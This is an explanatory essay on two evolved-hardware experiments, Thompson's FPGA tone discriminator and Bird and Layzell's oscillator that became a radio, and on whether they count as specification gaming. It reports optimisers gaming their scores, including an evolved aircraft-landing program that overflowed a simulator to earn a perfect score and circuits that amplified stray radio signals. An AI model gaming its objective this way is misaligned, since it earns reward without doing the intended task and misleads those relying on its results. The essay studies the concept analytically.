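# Evolved circuits that used unmodelled physics: Thompson's tone discriminator, Bird and Layzell's radio, and what counts as an exploit

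## Evolving circuits on real hardware, and the question of exploits

Evolutionary algorithms are searches that imitate natural selection. They vary a set of candidate designs, score each one and build the next set from the better ones. In the 1990s and early 2000s, researchers at the University of Sussex used them to design electronic circuits, testing the candidates on physical hardware instead of in simulation. Two of the results later became standard examples of AI systems gaming their specifications.

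Adrian Thompson evolved the first of these circuits on a reprogrammable digital chip. It gives one steady output voltage for a 1 kHz tone and another for a 10 kHz tone. It performed worse when he froze certain cells that had no wired path to the output. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the work. The paper comes from a 1996 conference, so citations use both dates.

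The second came from Paul Layzell's attempts to evolve oscillators, circuits that generate their own repeating signal. Some of his high-scoring circuits picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating stably. Jon Bird and Layzell described the result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna includes both cases in her list *Specification Gaming Examples*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many entries involve a software bug. In one from 1998, an evolved program for landing aircraft applied forces so large that they overflowed the physics simulator, which estimated them as zero and awarded a perfect score. The Sussex circuits were not evolved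 in a simulator, and Thompson's did the job he had set. So it is not obvious what either circuit did wrong, or whether the same objection applies to both.

### How the search works

Thompson's run is a good example of an evolutionary algorithm because the recipe was fairly conventional (he used a genetic algorithm, the variety that works on strings of symbols). Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits, and each string described one circuit. The run began with a population of fifty random strings and then repeated the same few steps:

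1. The computer built each circuit on the chip, fed it test tones and measured the output. A formula, the fitness function, turned the measurements into a single number, the circuit's score.
2. The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It chose parents for the other 49 places by rank, so that the best string could expect twice as many offspring as the middling one. This is selection.
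3. With a probability of 0.7, it cut two parent strings at the same point and joined the front of one to the back of the other. This is crossover.
4. It flipped a few bits at random, 2.7 per string on average. This is mutation.

Nothing in this loop refers to electronics. The program never checks whether a circuit looks sensible, and its only information about the experimenter's aims is the score. The experimenter expresses those aims through the fitness function and the choice of hardware and test conditions. The hardware and test conditions matter more than one might think.

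The fitness function must also reward small improvements, because a random starting population contains nothing that can do the task. Thompson's earlier experiments, which scored only whether the output voltage was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and logic 1, failed. A formula that rewards partial progress works better, but it also rewards behaviour that falls short of the task, which partly explains the scores of Layzell's radio circuits.

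### A chip that takes its wiring from memory

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit can be changed after it leaves the factory, unlike an ordinary chip, whose wiring is fixed. It contains an array of small logic cells, and bits in its memory set what each cell computes and which neighbours it connects to. Writing new bits produces a new circuit within moments.

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 rows of 64 cells, and confined evolution to a ten-by-ten corner. Each cell could compute any logical function of two inputs and take those inputs from the cells to its north, east, south and west. Eighteen configuration bits for each of the hundred cells make up the 1,800-bit string, which allows about 10<sup>542</sup> settings. None of them could damage this chip, because its internal connections run in only one direction and two outputs can never be connected to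 each other. Thompson could therefore let the algorithm try any setting, including ones that no engineer would consider. For the same kind of work, Layzell built a board of programmable switches into which he plugged loose components such as transistors.

An evolutionary algorithm can score a string of bits by simulating the circuit the bits describe, or by loading them onto a chip and measuring the output. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1996), in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, call the first method extrinsic evolution and the second intrinsic evolution.

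A simulation calculates a circuit's output from equations, so an effect that the equations leave out can neither help nor hurt a candidate. Simulating transistors in full physical detail would bring many of these effects back, but Thompson and colleagues point out that this often takes too much computing time to be practical. On a real chip, anything that changes the voltage at the output pin changes the score, including the temperature of the room, a ripple in the power supply or the measuring instrument on the bench.

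"Unmodelled physics" is a convenient term for the effects that a model omits, as long as the writer specifies whose model. A semiconductor physicist's model of a chip includes temperature, but a digital designer's doesn't, and neither is likely to include a nearby PC.

Intrinsic evolution thus prevents a candidate from scoring well by exploiting a simulator error, such as an overflow, because its score comes from voltages measured on real hardware. Those voltages were measured in one laboratory, however, so the score does not show whether the circuit would work under other conditions.

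### Gates, stray capacitance and oscillators

A logic gate in a textbook takes in 0s and 1s and puts out a 0 or a 1, but physically it is an amplifier. An inverter, the gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, might run from a 5-volt supply and amplify changes in its input a hundredfold. When the input is exactly at its balance point, the output is halfway, at 2.5 volts. If the input then rises by a fortieth of a volt, the output falls by 2.5 volts to zero, the lowest it can go. Almost any input therefore pushes the output to one end of its range or the other, and engineers label the two ends 0 and 1.

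Thompson describes gates as "high-gain arrangements of a few transistors", and their voltages can fall between the levels that represent 0 and 1. Digital designers follow rules of structure and timing that stop those in-between voltages from mattering. The description in 0s and 1s, known as the digital abstraction, holds only while designers follow these rules. Thompson's fitness function contained no such rules.

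Capacitance is the other piece of physics needed to understand both cases. A capacitor is a pair of conductors separated by an insulator. It stores charge, which takes time to flow in and out, so it slows any signal that has to charge it. Two neighbouring wires on a chip form a small capacitor, and so do the parts of every transistor. Engineers call this unintended capacitance parasitic and mostly regard it as a nuisance, because it delays signals and lets one wire disturb another. Bird and Layzell mention it as a possible source of the timing in Thompson's circuit.

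Capacitors that engineers install deliberately are the usual way to set the pace of an oscillator. In a simple design, current flows through a resistor into a capacitor. The capacitor's voltage climbs until it reaches a threshold, the circuit switches over, the capacitor drains, and the cycle starts again. If the supply voltage is $V_s$, the resistance $R$ and the capacitance $C$, the voltage of a capacitor that starts out empty is

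$$V(t) = V_s\left(1 - e^{-t/RC}\right).$$

The product $RC$, the time constant, is the time the capacitor takes to reach about 63% of the supply voltage. A larger resistor or capacitor slows the cycle and so lowers the frequency.

This is awkward on a chip. For example, a 10,000-ohm resistor and a 10-nanofarad capacitor have a time constant of a tenth of a millisecond, which suits signals in the kilohertz range. If a stray capacitance of one picofarad replaces the capacitor, the time constant falls to ten nanoseconds, which is ten thousand times too short. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so designers generally add them outside it, which Bird and Layzell note comes "at some expense".

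Thompson and Layzell deliberately left out the usual means of keeping time to see whether evolution could get slow, orderly behaviour out of fast components without it. Thompson gave his circuits no clock and no components outside the chip. Layzell's circuits had transistors but no capacitors. Any successful circuit therefore had to get its timing from a source that a textbook design would not use, which makes it harder to treat the strangeness of the results as a sign that something had gone wrong.

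### What the experimenters scored, asked for and wanted

Arguments about these circuits tend to confuse three things an experimenter can mean by "the goal". The score is what the fitness function computes. The stated task is what the experimenters said the circuit should do. The purpose is why they wanted such a circuit.

| | Thompson's tone experiment | Layzell's oscillator experiment |
|---|---|---|
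| Score | The gap between the average output voltage for one tone and for the other | The strength of the output signal, plus a bonus that grows as its frequency nears the target and holds steady |
| Stated task | Discriminate between 1 kHz and 10 kHz square waves, ideally with 5 volts for one and 0 for the other | Oscillate at a chosen frequency |
| Purpose | Take a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, and show what evolution can do when it may use the silicon's physics freely | Obtain precise timing without capacitors, and study how hardware evolution works |

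A circuit can score well without performing the task, as the radio circuits did. It can also perform the task but be of little use for the intended purpose, for example because it works only on the chip where it evolved. The phrase "literal specification" in the definition of specification gaming fits the score best, but people also use it to mean the stated task, so whether a circuit counts as specification gaming can depend on which meaning is used.

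The word "exploit" can also mislead. In the Sussex papers it is a neutral verb meaning to make use of something. Thompson even uses it in praise of a human engineer, the chip designer Carver Mead, whose philosophy was to exploit the behaviours that semiconductor structures naturally show. Bird and Layzell write that unconstrained evolution on hardware will "potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour", and they count this among its attractions, while admitting that the resulting circuits do not always generalise well. Calling a solution "an exploit", however, implies that it is illegitimate, and an author's use of the verb is not evidence that they would have agreed with that judgement.

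### From Sussex to the lists of AI failures

The radio reached readers outside engineering early on. In the New Scientist story *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Graham-Rowe (2002) wrote that the circuit had "stunned engineers" by becoming a radio receiver, and called it an accidental reinvention of the radio.

Thompson's circuit reached AI safety less directly. Irpan (2018) is a long blog post on the difficulties of deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by rewarding what it does) by Alex Irpan, who had worked on the method at Google Brain. He observed that anything that earns the reward counts as good to such a system, even when the reward does not come "for the right reasons". He gave the evolved circuit, which needed a gate that was not connected to the rest, as a "classic" example from outside his field. He objected to how the circuit got its result but did not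 claim that the result was wrong.

Krakovna announced her master list in the same year, in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She compiled it from several older lists and thanked Irpan among the contributors. She conceded that the category was somewhat vague, but she meant it for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". In a copy of the spreadsheet that another user posted online, the entry "Logic gate" cites Thompson's paper and credits Irpan's post as the source. It describes a circuit with a disconnected gate "that was necessary for it to function" and adds in brackets that the algorithm was exploiting peculiarities of the hardware. The entry "Oscillator" cites Bird and Layzell and credits nobody. Its single sentence describes a genetic algorithm that was supposed to configure an oscillator "but instead makes a radio".

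The "Oscillator" entry describes a task and a failure to do it, though it omits that other runs of the same experiment did produce working oscillators. The "Logic gate" entry describes the circuit's odd internal workings without giving a task or mentioning that the circuit told the two tones apart, so it is unclear whether the example meets the list's own definition.

The radio has since been cited outside the list as well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), a mathematical treatment of the subject, opens with three examples of what can go wrong when one optimises a stand-in for the real goal. They are a boat-racing game, the evolved radio circuit and university admissions.

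Krakovna and colleagues argue that when a program benefits from a simulator bug, the underlying problem is a failure of abstraction, in which the designers made a false assumption about the world, perhaps without noticing it. That idea applies to hardware as well as software. They also place unexpected solutions on a spectrum. A celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo is at the desirable end, and a robot arm that flipped a Lego block over instead of stacking it is at the other. But they say they have no objective way of telling the two sorts apart.

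Short of an objective test, there are at least four more definite questions that people seem to have in mind when they call a solution an exploit:

1. Did the circuit do the stated task, or did it only score well?
2. Did it break a rule that somebody had set, or only depart from a model that designers usually rely on?
3. Does it still work when the chip, the temperature or the surroundings change?
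4. Would the people who ran the experiment accept the circuit once they knew how it worked?

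## Thompson's tone discriminator

Most accounts of Thompson's circuit focus on the cells that affected its behaviour although no wire led from them to the output. A stranger finding came three years later, when Thompson and Layzell showed that the circuit responds to the length of a pulse even though its gates are inactive for almost all of that pulse.

### A timing problem with no timekeeper

The input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates abruptly between low and high. At 1 kHz the wave repeats every millisecond, and at 10 kHz every tenth of a millisecond. (The actual test frequencies were 1.042 and 10.416 kHz, which were easier to generate.) Each logic cell on the chip responds to a change in its input in less than five nanoseconds, so the periods the circuit had to tell apart were tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of times longer than the response time of its parts.

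Telling the two tones apart is easy with ordinary equipment. According to Davidson (1997), in the New Scientist feature *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a human designer would use a clock and count its ticks between one peak of the wave and the next. The slower tone would give ten times as many ticks. A resistor and a capacitor outside the chip would also work. Thompson agreed that either the clock or these components would have made the task trivial, and he supplied neither. He wrote, "Many people thought this would not be possible", but did not name them.

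Each high pulse lasts about 50 microseconds in the fast tone and about 500 in the slow one. A signal passing through all hundred cells in a row, at five nanoseconds each, would come out after half a microsecond, only a hundredth of the length of the shorter pulse. Cells connected in a ring can act as a crude clock, called a ring oscillator, by passing a signal around repeatedly. But according to Davidson, Thompson thought one was unlikely to evolve because it would need far more than the hundred cells available.

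Each cell on the chip contains a function unit, which computes a logical function, and has four outputs, one towards each neighbour. The configuration bits set each output to carry either the function unit's result or a signal arriving from one of the other sides. A cell can therefore pass signals between its neighbours while its own function unit does something unrelated or nothing useful, which matters for the argument about unconnected cells.

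Thompson fixed the positions of the input and output before the run. He set all the cells outside the ten-by-ten corner to constant values and did not use the longer wires that cross the chip. The 1,800 bits determined everything else about the circuit.

### How a circuit earned its score

To test a candidate, the computer reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second tones with no gaps between them. Five were at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz, in a random order that changed every time. During each tone, an analogue integrator added up the voltage at the output pin over each of 256 short slices of time. A converter turned each slice's total into a number from 0 to 255, and software added these numbers together. The reading for a tone could range from zero to about 65,000 and was proportional to the average output voltage while the tone played.

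If $i_t$ is the reading for tone number $t$, $S_1$ the set of five 1 kHz tones and $S_{10}$ the set of five 10 kHz tones, the score was

$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t-k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|,\qquad k_1=\frac{1}{30730.746},\quad k_2=\frac{1}{30527.973}.$$

Thompson used a measurement to choose the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that simply copied its input to its output would score zero. Such a circuit's output is high half the time, so the integrator should give the same reading for both tones, roughly half its maximum. In practice the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, and the constants cancelled this difference. When Thompson had set both constants to 1, the difference gave copying circuits a small score, and the search got stuck on them because they were a local optimum, a design that no small change improves.

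The constants also let us estimate the scores of other outputs. If a circuit that copies its input gives a reading of about 30,500, a steady 5 volts should give about twice that, or 61,000. For a circuit that puts out 5 volts whatever the input, the first term is then $5 \times 61{,}000 / 30{,}731 \approx 9.92$ and the second is $5 \times 61{,}000 / 30{,}528 \approx 9.99$. The score is a tenth of the difference, or about 0.007. A perfect circuit scores about 1 because one of the terms is zero.

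| Output of the circuit | Reading at 1 kHz | Reading at 10 kHz | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 30,731 | 30,528 | 0 |
| Steady 5 V for both tones | about 61,000 | about 61,000 | about 0.007 |
| Steady 5 V for 1 kHz, copies the input for 10 kHz | about 61,000 | 30,528 | about 0.5 |
| Steady 5 V for one tone, 0 V for the other | about 61,000 | 0 | about 1 |

The score is roughly the gap between the two average voltages, as a fraction of 5 volts. (The axis of Thompson's graph of scores runs up to 2.00, so he may have plotted them on a different scale, which would not affect the comparison between the rows.) The vertical bars in the formula mean that the sign of the gap doesn't matter, so a circuit could go high for the slow tone and low for the fast one, or the other way round. Thompson allowed both on purpose, because a search is more likely to succeed when more answers are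 acceptable.

Testing each candidate on ten half-second tones took five seconds. With 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, the run required 250,000 tests, or about two weeks of continuous testing. Thompson reports that it took two to three weeks. He was working on another project at the time, so he said the experiment "consumed no human time".

### Five thousand generations

An oscilloscope, which draws a voltage as a line on a screen, stayed connected to the output pin throughout the run. The table shows the best circuit of the generation at several points.

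| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Steady 5 V | Steady 5 V |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Not yet steady |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with odd waveforms | Mostly low, with odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
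| 3,500 | Steady 0 V, apart from rare spikes in the output | Steady 5 V, apart from rare spikes in the output |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady 5 V |

The best of the fifty initial random circuits had a constant output, and Thompson attributed its slightly positive score to noise. The arithmetic above suggests that the score would have been slightly positive even without noise, because the two constants are not quite equal.

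The best circuit of generation 220 produced an imperfect copy of its input. Whenever the output should have been steadily high, it carried a very fast ripple, faster than the chip can switch between logic levels, so the voltage wobbled slightly below its normal high value. An exact copy scores nothing, so the circuit's lead must have come from the ways its output differed from the input, perhaps including this ripple. The ripple is also an early sign that the cells were not behaving as gates with two states.

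By generation 1,100 the search had half a solution, with a steady output for the slow tone. By generation 1,400 it had lost that behaviour, an apparent step backwards that the scoring formula explains. A circuit that is steady for one tone and copies the other scores about 0.5. A circuit with messy output scores higher if its average voltages for the two tones differ by more than 2.5 volts, because the formula does not measure how ragged the waveforms are. Thompson remarks that the waveforms of generation 2,550 would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer".

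Later in the run, a ragged output did lower fitness. Once the average output was near 5 volts for one tone and near 0 for the other, only removing the remaining pulses and glitches could raise fitness further. The output therefore ended up clean and digital, although no term in the formula specifically rewards a steady voltage. The polarity also reversed at some point before generation 2,800, which did not affect fitness.

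The last spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson continued the run for about another thousand generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. On the oscilloscope it appeared perfect, with the output moving cleanly between 0 and 5 volts and no visible delay when the tone changed.

In this run, the fifty strings had already converged to a single "species" of close relatives before the scores began to rise, and almost all the progress came from small changes to one family of designs. Few users of genetic algorithms would have expected this, because the usual idea is that a search needs a varied population and is more or less over once the candidates have become alike. The result fitted a theory by Thompson's colleague Inman Harvey, which Thompson had also used to choose the mutation rate.

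Thompson then tested the circuit on frequencies not used during its evolution. At the temperature of the original run, the output was a steady 5 volts from about 4.5 kHz upwards and a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz. In between, it pulsed rapidly between the two levels, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. So the circuit had a cut-off with a fair margin on both sides, and did not just recognise two particular signals. The cut-off moved when the chip was warmer or cooler.

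### Which cells the circuit used

The final configuration contained many intertwined feedback paths. To find out which parts contributed to the output, Thompson first traced every route through wires and function units that could lead to it. He counted every input to a function unit as potentially important, even where the function should have ignored it, because nobody knew how such units behave inside unclocked loops. About half the cells had no route to the output.

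A route in the circuit diagram doesn't prove that a cell contributes, so he ran a second test, called clamping. Every cell contains a one-bit memory that the experiment had not used. He could freeze a cell's output at 0 or 1 by making it output this stored bit instead of the result of its function. A program froze a randomly chosen cell at a random value and measured the score. It released the cell if the score fell, left it frozen otherwise, and then tried another. Over many rounds, this built up the largest set of cells that he could freeze together without lowering the score.

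Freezing some of the cells in the top left corner lowered the score too slightly for even the program's longer tests to detect, but once it had frozen several of them, the damage was obvious. Thompson tested these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time for stray spikes. His boundary between cells that matter and cells that don't therefore depends partly on how small an effect counts.

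Thompson ended up with a circuit of 32 cells. His first test had ruled out a few of these because no route led from them to the output. They are known as the grey cells because he shaded them grey in his diagram. Freezing them made the circuit worse, so they had to be influencing it by some means other than the normal wiring between cells. Thompson suggested a very local effect on neighbouring components, through either the shared power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

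Freezing one of the grey cells in the top left corner had only a small effect, causing some unwanted pulses in the output or a short delay before the output changed when the tone did. Only the grey cell at the bottom right was critical, and freezing its function unit degraded the circuit severely. The output of that function unit went nowhere, as the legend has it, but two live connections ran through the same cell to other parts of the circuit.

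### A circuit that is still while the pulse lasts

"But really, I don't have the faintest idea how it works," Thompson told Davidson in 1997. He guessed that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the signal, which interfered with the original in a way that depended on its frequency. To check, he needed to see the voltages inside the circuit, but the chip gave him only digital access to them.

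In 1999 Thompson and Layzell published a proper investigation of the circuit. They first treated the cells as ordinary logic gates, knowing this might be wrong, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts. Parts A and B contained a kind of feedback loop that digital designers forbid, because nothing controls when a signal can go round it. Part C was a smaller loop that supplied the circuit's output.

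Many of the gates in the diagram were of a type in which one input can make the other irrelevant. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so a 0 on one input fixes the output at 0 whatever the other input is. Whenever the circuit's input went high, a cascade of such gates cut every loop in parts A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in these two parts settled at fixed values, which they held until the input went low again. Part C, meanwhile, fed its output back to itself and so held whatever value it had.

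Thompson and Layzell had noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, so they replaced the tones with single pulses, which had not been used during evolution. A short pulse switched the output to high, and further short pulses left it there. One long pulse switched it back to low. The length of time the input stayed low between pulses made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side was enough to separate a pulse from others. After the pulse ended, the output wavered briefly and reached the correct level within 200 nanoseconds.

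The circuit's behaviour is hard to reconcile with its logic diagram. A long pulse lasts about 500 microseconds and a short one about 50. In both cases the gates settle within the first 20 nanoseconds and hold the same values until the pulse ends. But the circuit responds differently to the end of a long pulse than to the end of a short one. Some physical quantity other than the logic values in the diagram must therefore vary with the time elapsed during the pulse.

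The obvious suspicion was that the gates were not really at rest, so Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways.

They first measured the current drawn from the power supply. A chip of this type draws most of its current when its internal voltages change, and during a pulse the current fell back to its resting level. They then routed internal signals, one at a time, to a pin to observe them. This sometimes disrupted the circuit or stopped it from working, a common problem with such measurements. But for every feedback loop, they observed at least one signal while the circuit was telling the pulses apart correctly, and they saw no activity during a pulse.

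Voltage spikes too brief to reach an outside pin could still have been circulating. A hand-designed "glitch-catcher" on the chip itself tested for these. It used two cells and worked as a one-bit memory that a passing spike would flip. A spike strong enough to keep going round a loop for tens of microseconds should have triggered it, but it detected nothing in any of the loops.

Each of these tests has a weakness (a probe can disturb what it measures, and a power reading can miss something small), but their weaknesses differ and they all gave the same result. That result also counts against Thompson's 1997 guess, because delayed copies of a signal can't interfere with it if nothing in the circuit is changing.

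### The first ancestor that could tell the tones apart

Thompson and Layzell also went back through the generations of the run to the first circuit that responded to the input frequency. Its output was low during a pulse. After the pulse, it oscillated steadily at one of two frequencies, depending on whether the pulse had been long or short. Its immediate predecessor also oscillated after a pulse, but always at the lower frequency.

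The two circuits had the same logic diagram. The mutations between them had changed only details that should have made no logical difference, such as which neighbour supplied an input that the cell's function ignored. Yet the search made its first progress on the problem through such a change. The feedback loops were also physically the same, which was a further reason to doubt that circulating spikes were responsible.

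The final circuit still contains something like this ancestor. When the input falls and frees the loops, part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on some starting condition set by the length of the pulse. Parts B and C detect the difference within the first 100 nanoseconds or so and turn it into a steady high or low output, which part C holds until the next pulse ends. Thompson and Layzell understood this second half of the process well enough to reproduce it in simulation.

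It also explains the role of the grey cells. The signals from part A have to reach B and C with the right delays, and every grey cell is on or next to their path. When Thompson and Layzell altered the delays in their simulation, the results resembled those of interfering with the grey cells on the chip. The grey cells therefore fine-tune some sensitive delays, but the circuit's main timing mechanism is elsewhere.

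The circuit's timing mechanism is still unexplained. Thompson and Layzell ruled out circuit activity of any kind, including spikes and the slow "beats" between two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency. They also ruled out metastability, in which a loop hovers between 0 and 1 for a while before settling on one of them, and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate chips reproduced the timing, so it seems to depend on some property of this kind of chip that the logic diagram leaves out.

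Their best guess was that a parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges while the input is high. By a rough calculation, a stray capacitance of one picofarad would need a resistance of 100 million ohms to give a time constant of 100 microseconds. No ordinary connection on a chip has a resistance that high, though a leakage path through a nominally switched-off transistor might. The guess would also have to account for why the timing restarts after as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input, when the build-up during a pulse takes hundreds of times longer.

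Thompson and Layzell were more interested in whether an engineer could rely on such a circuit than in the mystery itself. They worried that it might run correctly for a long time and then start behaving differently, which five-second tests would never reveal. They considered this highly unlikely, because every high half of the input wave forces the gates back to the same fixed state, so irregularities have little chance of building up from one cycle to the next. This argument covers the logic values but not the unknown quantity that records the time. Judging by the single-pulse tests, that quantity also seems to start afresh with each pulse.

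### What the retellings get wrong

The best-known popular account of the experiment is Damn Interesting's web article *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007). It gets the outline right but several details wrong. Later writers have relied on it. For example, *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the electronics magazine Elektor, lists it as a reference.

Accounts differ on how many cells the circuit used. Damn Interesting gives 37 of the chip's 100 logic gates, as do other accounts, but Thompson's own figure is 32. The larger number probably comes from Davidson, who wrote that 32 cells were essential and that "a further five" had no route to the output, which makes 37 in total. But Thompson gives 32 as the total for the whole working circuit, and his diagram of that circuit includes the cells with no route to the output, shaded grey, so the sum appears to count them twice.

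The reported effect of the grey cells has also grown. In Davidson's article, the circuit stopped working if Thompson disconnected the five cells. In the version published ten years later, disabling any one of them destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson had reported stray pulses or a slight delay for the cells in the top left, and severe damage only for the one at the bottom right.

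Damn Interesting also names magnetic fields as the most likely link between the grey cells and the rest of the circuit. Thompson had suggested electromagnetic coupling and the power supply wiring as possibilities, and the later analysis traced the influence to signal delays without concluding that magnetism was responsible. The article says the success rate had risen above 50% at generation 1,400, but Thompson's test had no success rate. It measured average voltages, and the circuit never gave answers that could be marked right or wrong.

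Some accounts exaggerate how much better the circuit was than a human design. Davidson says it used fewer than a tenth of the components a designer would have needed. Thompson gave no ratio in his paper. He thought it reasonable to claim that the circuit used significantly less silicon than a human design would, but added that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers".

The 1996 paper covers only the two tones. The spoken words "go" and "stop", which appear in both popular articles, come from a later demonstration. Davidson describes Thompson barking them into a microphone while the output rose and fell, and says that continuing the evolutionary process made this fairly easy to achieve. The later demonstration is presumably why people sometimes remember the tone discriminator as a voice recognition circuit.

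A more serious error is the claim that nobody has any idea how the circuit works. That was a fair summary of Thompson's own view in 1997, but it had been out of date for eight years when Damn Interesting wrote in 2007 that no one had "the foggiest notion". Elektor makes the more defensible point that a circuit people can't fully understand is hard or even impossible to verify fully. But Thompson and Layzell made some progress on a practical question about reliability without fully understanding the circuit.

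The entry in Krakovna's list describes a single gate that was necessary but disconnected, which is closer to the original than the story of five vital cells. This description fits the grey cell at the bottom right if "disconnected" refers only to the cell's function unit. Two working signals passed through that cell, and freezing the function unit probably disrupted the circuit by changing their timing.

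## Bird and Layzell's oscillator experiment and the radio

Thompson could not put a probe inside his chip, and Layzell built his own hardware partly for this reason. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Layzell (1998) complained that test equipment could not reach most of the circuitry in commercial FPGAs. They also limit the experimenter to logic cells, although nobody knew whether logic cells were the best components for evolving circuits. He wanted a board that would accept any kind of component and let him measure the voltage at any point.

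### The evolvable motherboard

The board is a triangular grid of wires, 48 each way, with programmable switches at the crossings. Components sit on up to six small plug-in boards, each using eight of the wires. A computer can set all of the switches, about 1,500 in total, in less than a millisecond. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10<sup>420</sup>. Most of them are useless, because closing many switches at once tends to connect every wire to every other.

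The board also had to withstand any setting the algorithm tried. A short circuit between the power lines could burn out a switch, which can carry only about 25 milliamps, and there were too many dangerous settings to list and forbid. Layzell instead arranged the supply so that any direct short had to pass through at least two switches, each with a resistance of at least 50 ohms when closed. With a 2.5-volt supply and at least 100 ohms in the path, Ohm's law limits the current to 25 milliamps, so no setting could destroy the board at that voltage.

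The switches are semiconductor devices that behave like small resistors, with a little capacitance and inductance, so they affect the circuit's behaviour as well as connecting its parts. Layzell saw this effect in an early trial of the board, in which the task was to evolve an inverter. He put a poor single-transistor inverter into a random starting population. Over 470 generations the best score tripled, although the circuit still used one transistor in essentially the same arrangement. Most of the improvement came from connecting the transistor to ground through several switches in parallel, which lowered the resistance of that connection. The radio circuits later used the switches in a much stranger way.

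### Why noise had to earn points

For the oscillator experiment, Layzell plugged in ten bipolar transistors, in which a small current at one terminal controls a larger current between the other two. The target frequency was 25 kHz, or one cycle every 40 microseconds. There were no capacitors, and Bird and Layzell cite the tone discriminator as evidence that evolution could produce a working circuit without them.

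Thompson had also evolved a slow oscillator earlier, though only in simulation and from logic gates. It used a hundred gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. By combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, it ran at 4 kHz, with a period roughly a hundred thousand times longer than the gate delay.

Transistors are a much harder starting point. An oscillator is an amplifier that feeds part of its output back to its input. The signal keeps going if it returns from each trip round the loop in step with itself and at least as strong as before. If each trip returns only 90% of the signal, it dies away, while at 110% even a trace of noise grows until the transistors can amplify no further.

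Logic gates amplify so strongly that a loop of them is likely to oscillate. A transistor amplifies usefully only while the voltages and currents at its terminals stay within a suitable range, known as its operating point. Ten randomly connected transistors are extremely unlikely to both meet this condition and form a working loop. Layzell confirmed this in preliminary experiments that scored circuits only on the frequency and amplitude of their oscillation.

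Like the scoring in Thompson's failed early experiments, this gave no credit for partial progress. Layzell had encountered a milder version of this problem when he evolved the inverter. Starting from a fully random population, evolution took about 2,000 generations to find a circuit that scored reliably above zero, then only about 50 more to improve it to near-perfect performance.

He therefore decided to reward the strength of a circuit's output, even if the output was only noise. This is a sensible intermediate goal, since an oscillator needs an amplifier and a feedback loop, and a circuit that amplifies noise already has the first. But the reward does not require a feedback loop, and a circuit can also raise its score by amplifying a signal from elsewhere.

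### The fitness function

The computer measured the output wave indirectly, through two devices. A rectifier turned the wave's strength into a steady voltage, and a frequency-to-voltage converter did the same for its frequency. After setting the switches, the computer waited 5 milliseconds for these devices to settle, then took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, one every 100 microseconds.

The converter prevented an error called aliasing. A 25 kHz wave completes two and a half cycles in the 100 microseconds between readings, so a computer that sampled the wave directly would have missed most of its ups and downs and could have mistaken it for a much slower wave. A circuit at the wrong frequency might then have scored as if it had the target frequency.

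The score was

$$\text{fitness}=\begin{cases}a+k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}}-\left|f_{\text{target}}-f\right|\right) & \text{if } f>60\ \text{Hz}\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f\le 60\ \text{Hz.}\end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the average amplitude and $f$ the average frequency over the 20 samples, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies. The expression in the large brackets is greatest when the average frequency is 25 kHz and shrinks on either side. The ratio $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ rewards steadiness, because it equals 1 only if all 20 readings agree. The constant $k$ comes from the converter, which put out 3 volts at 25 kHz. The converter's range ended at 6 volts, or 50 kHz, which is also where the frequency bonus falls to zero.

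Layzell set the 60 Hz floor to make sure that the converter was detecting oscillation and not mains hum, the faint 50 Hz signal that British household electricity induces in nearby circuits. Without the floor, the formula would have given a 50 Hz signal a bonus of only 0.006, but selection was by rank, so even tiny differences in score could matter. The floor removed only this bonus, so a circuit that amplified hum still earned points for its amplitude.

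The following scores are illustrative, for circuits that Bird and Layzell did not report. They are calculated with $a$ in volts and $k$ as 3 volts per 25 kHz.

| Hypothetical circuit | Amplitude | Average frequency | $f_{\min}/f_{\max}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady oscillator on target | 100 mV | 25 kHz | 1 | 3.10 |
| Amplifier of a received signal | 30 mV | 25 kHz | 0.95 | 2.88 |
| Steady oscillator at half the target frequency | 100 mV | 12.5 kHz | 1 | 1.60 |
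| Amplifier of irregular noise | 30 mV | 15 kHz | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| Amplifier of mains hum | 100 mV | 50 Hz | any | 0.10 |

For the received signal, the calculation is $0.03 + 0.95 \times 3 = 2.88$. For the oscillator at half the target frequency, it is $0.1 + 3 \times 0.5 = 1.6$.

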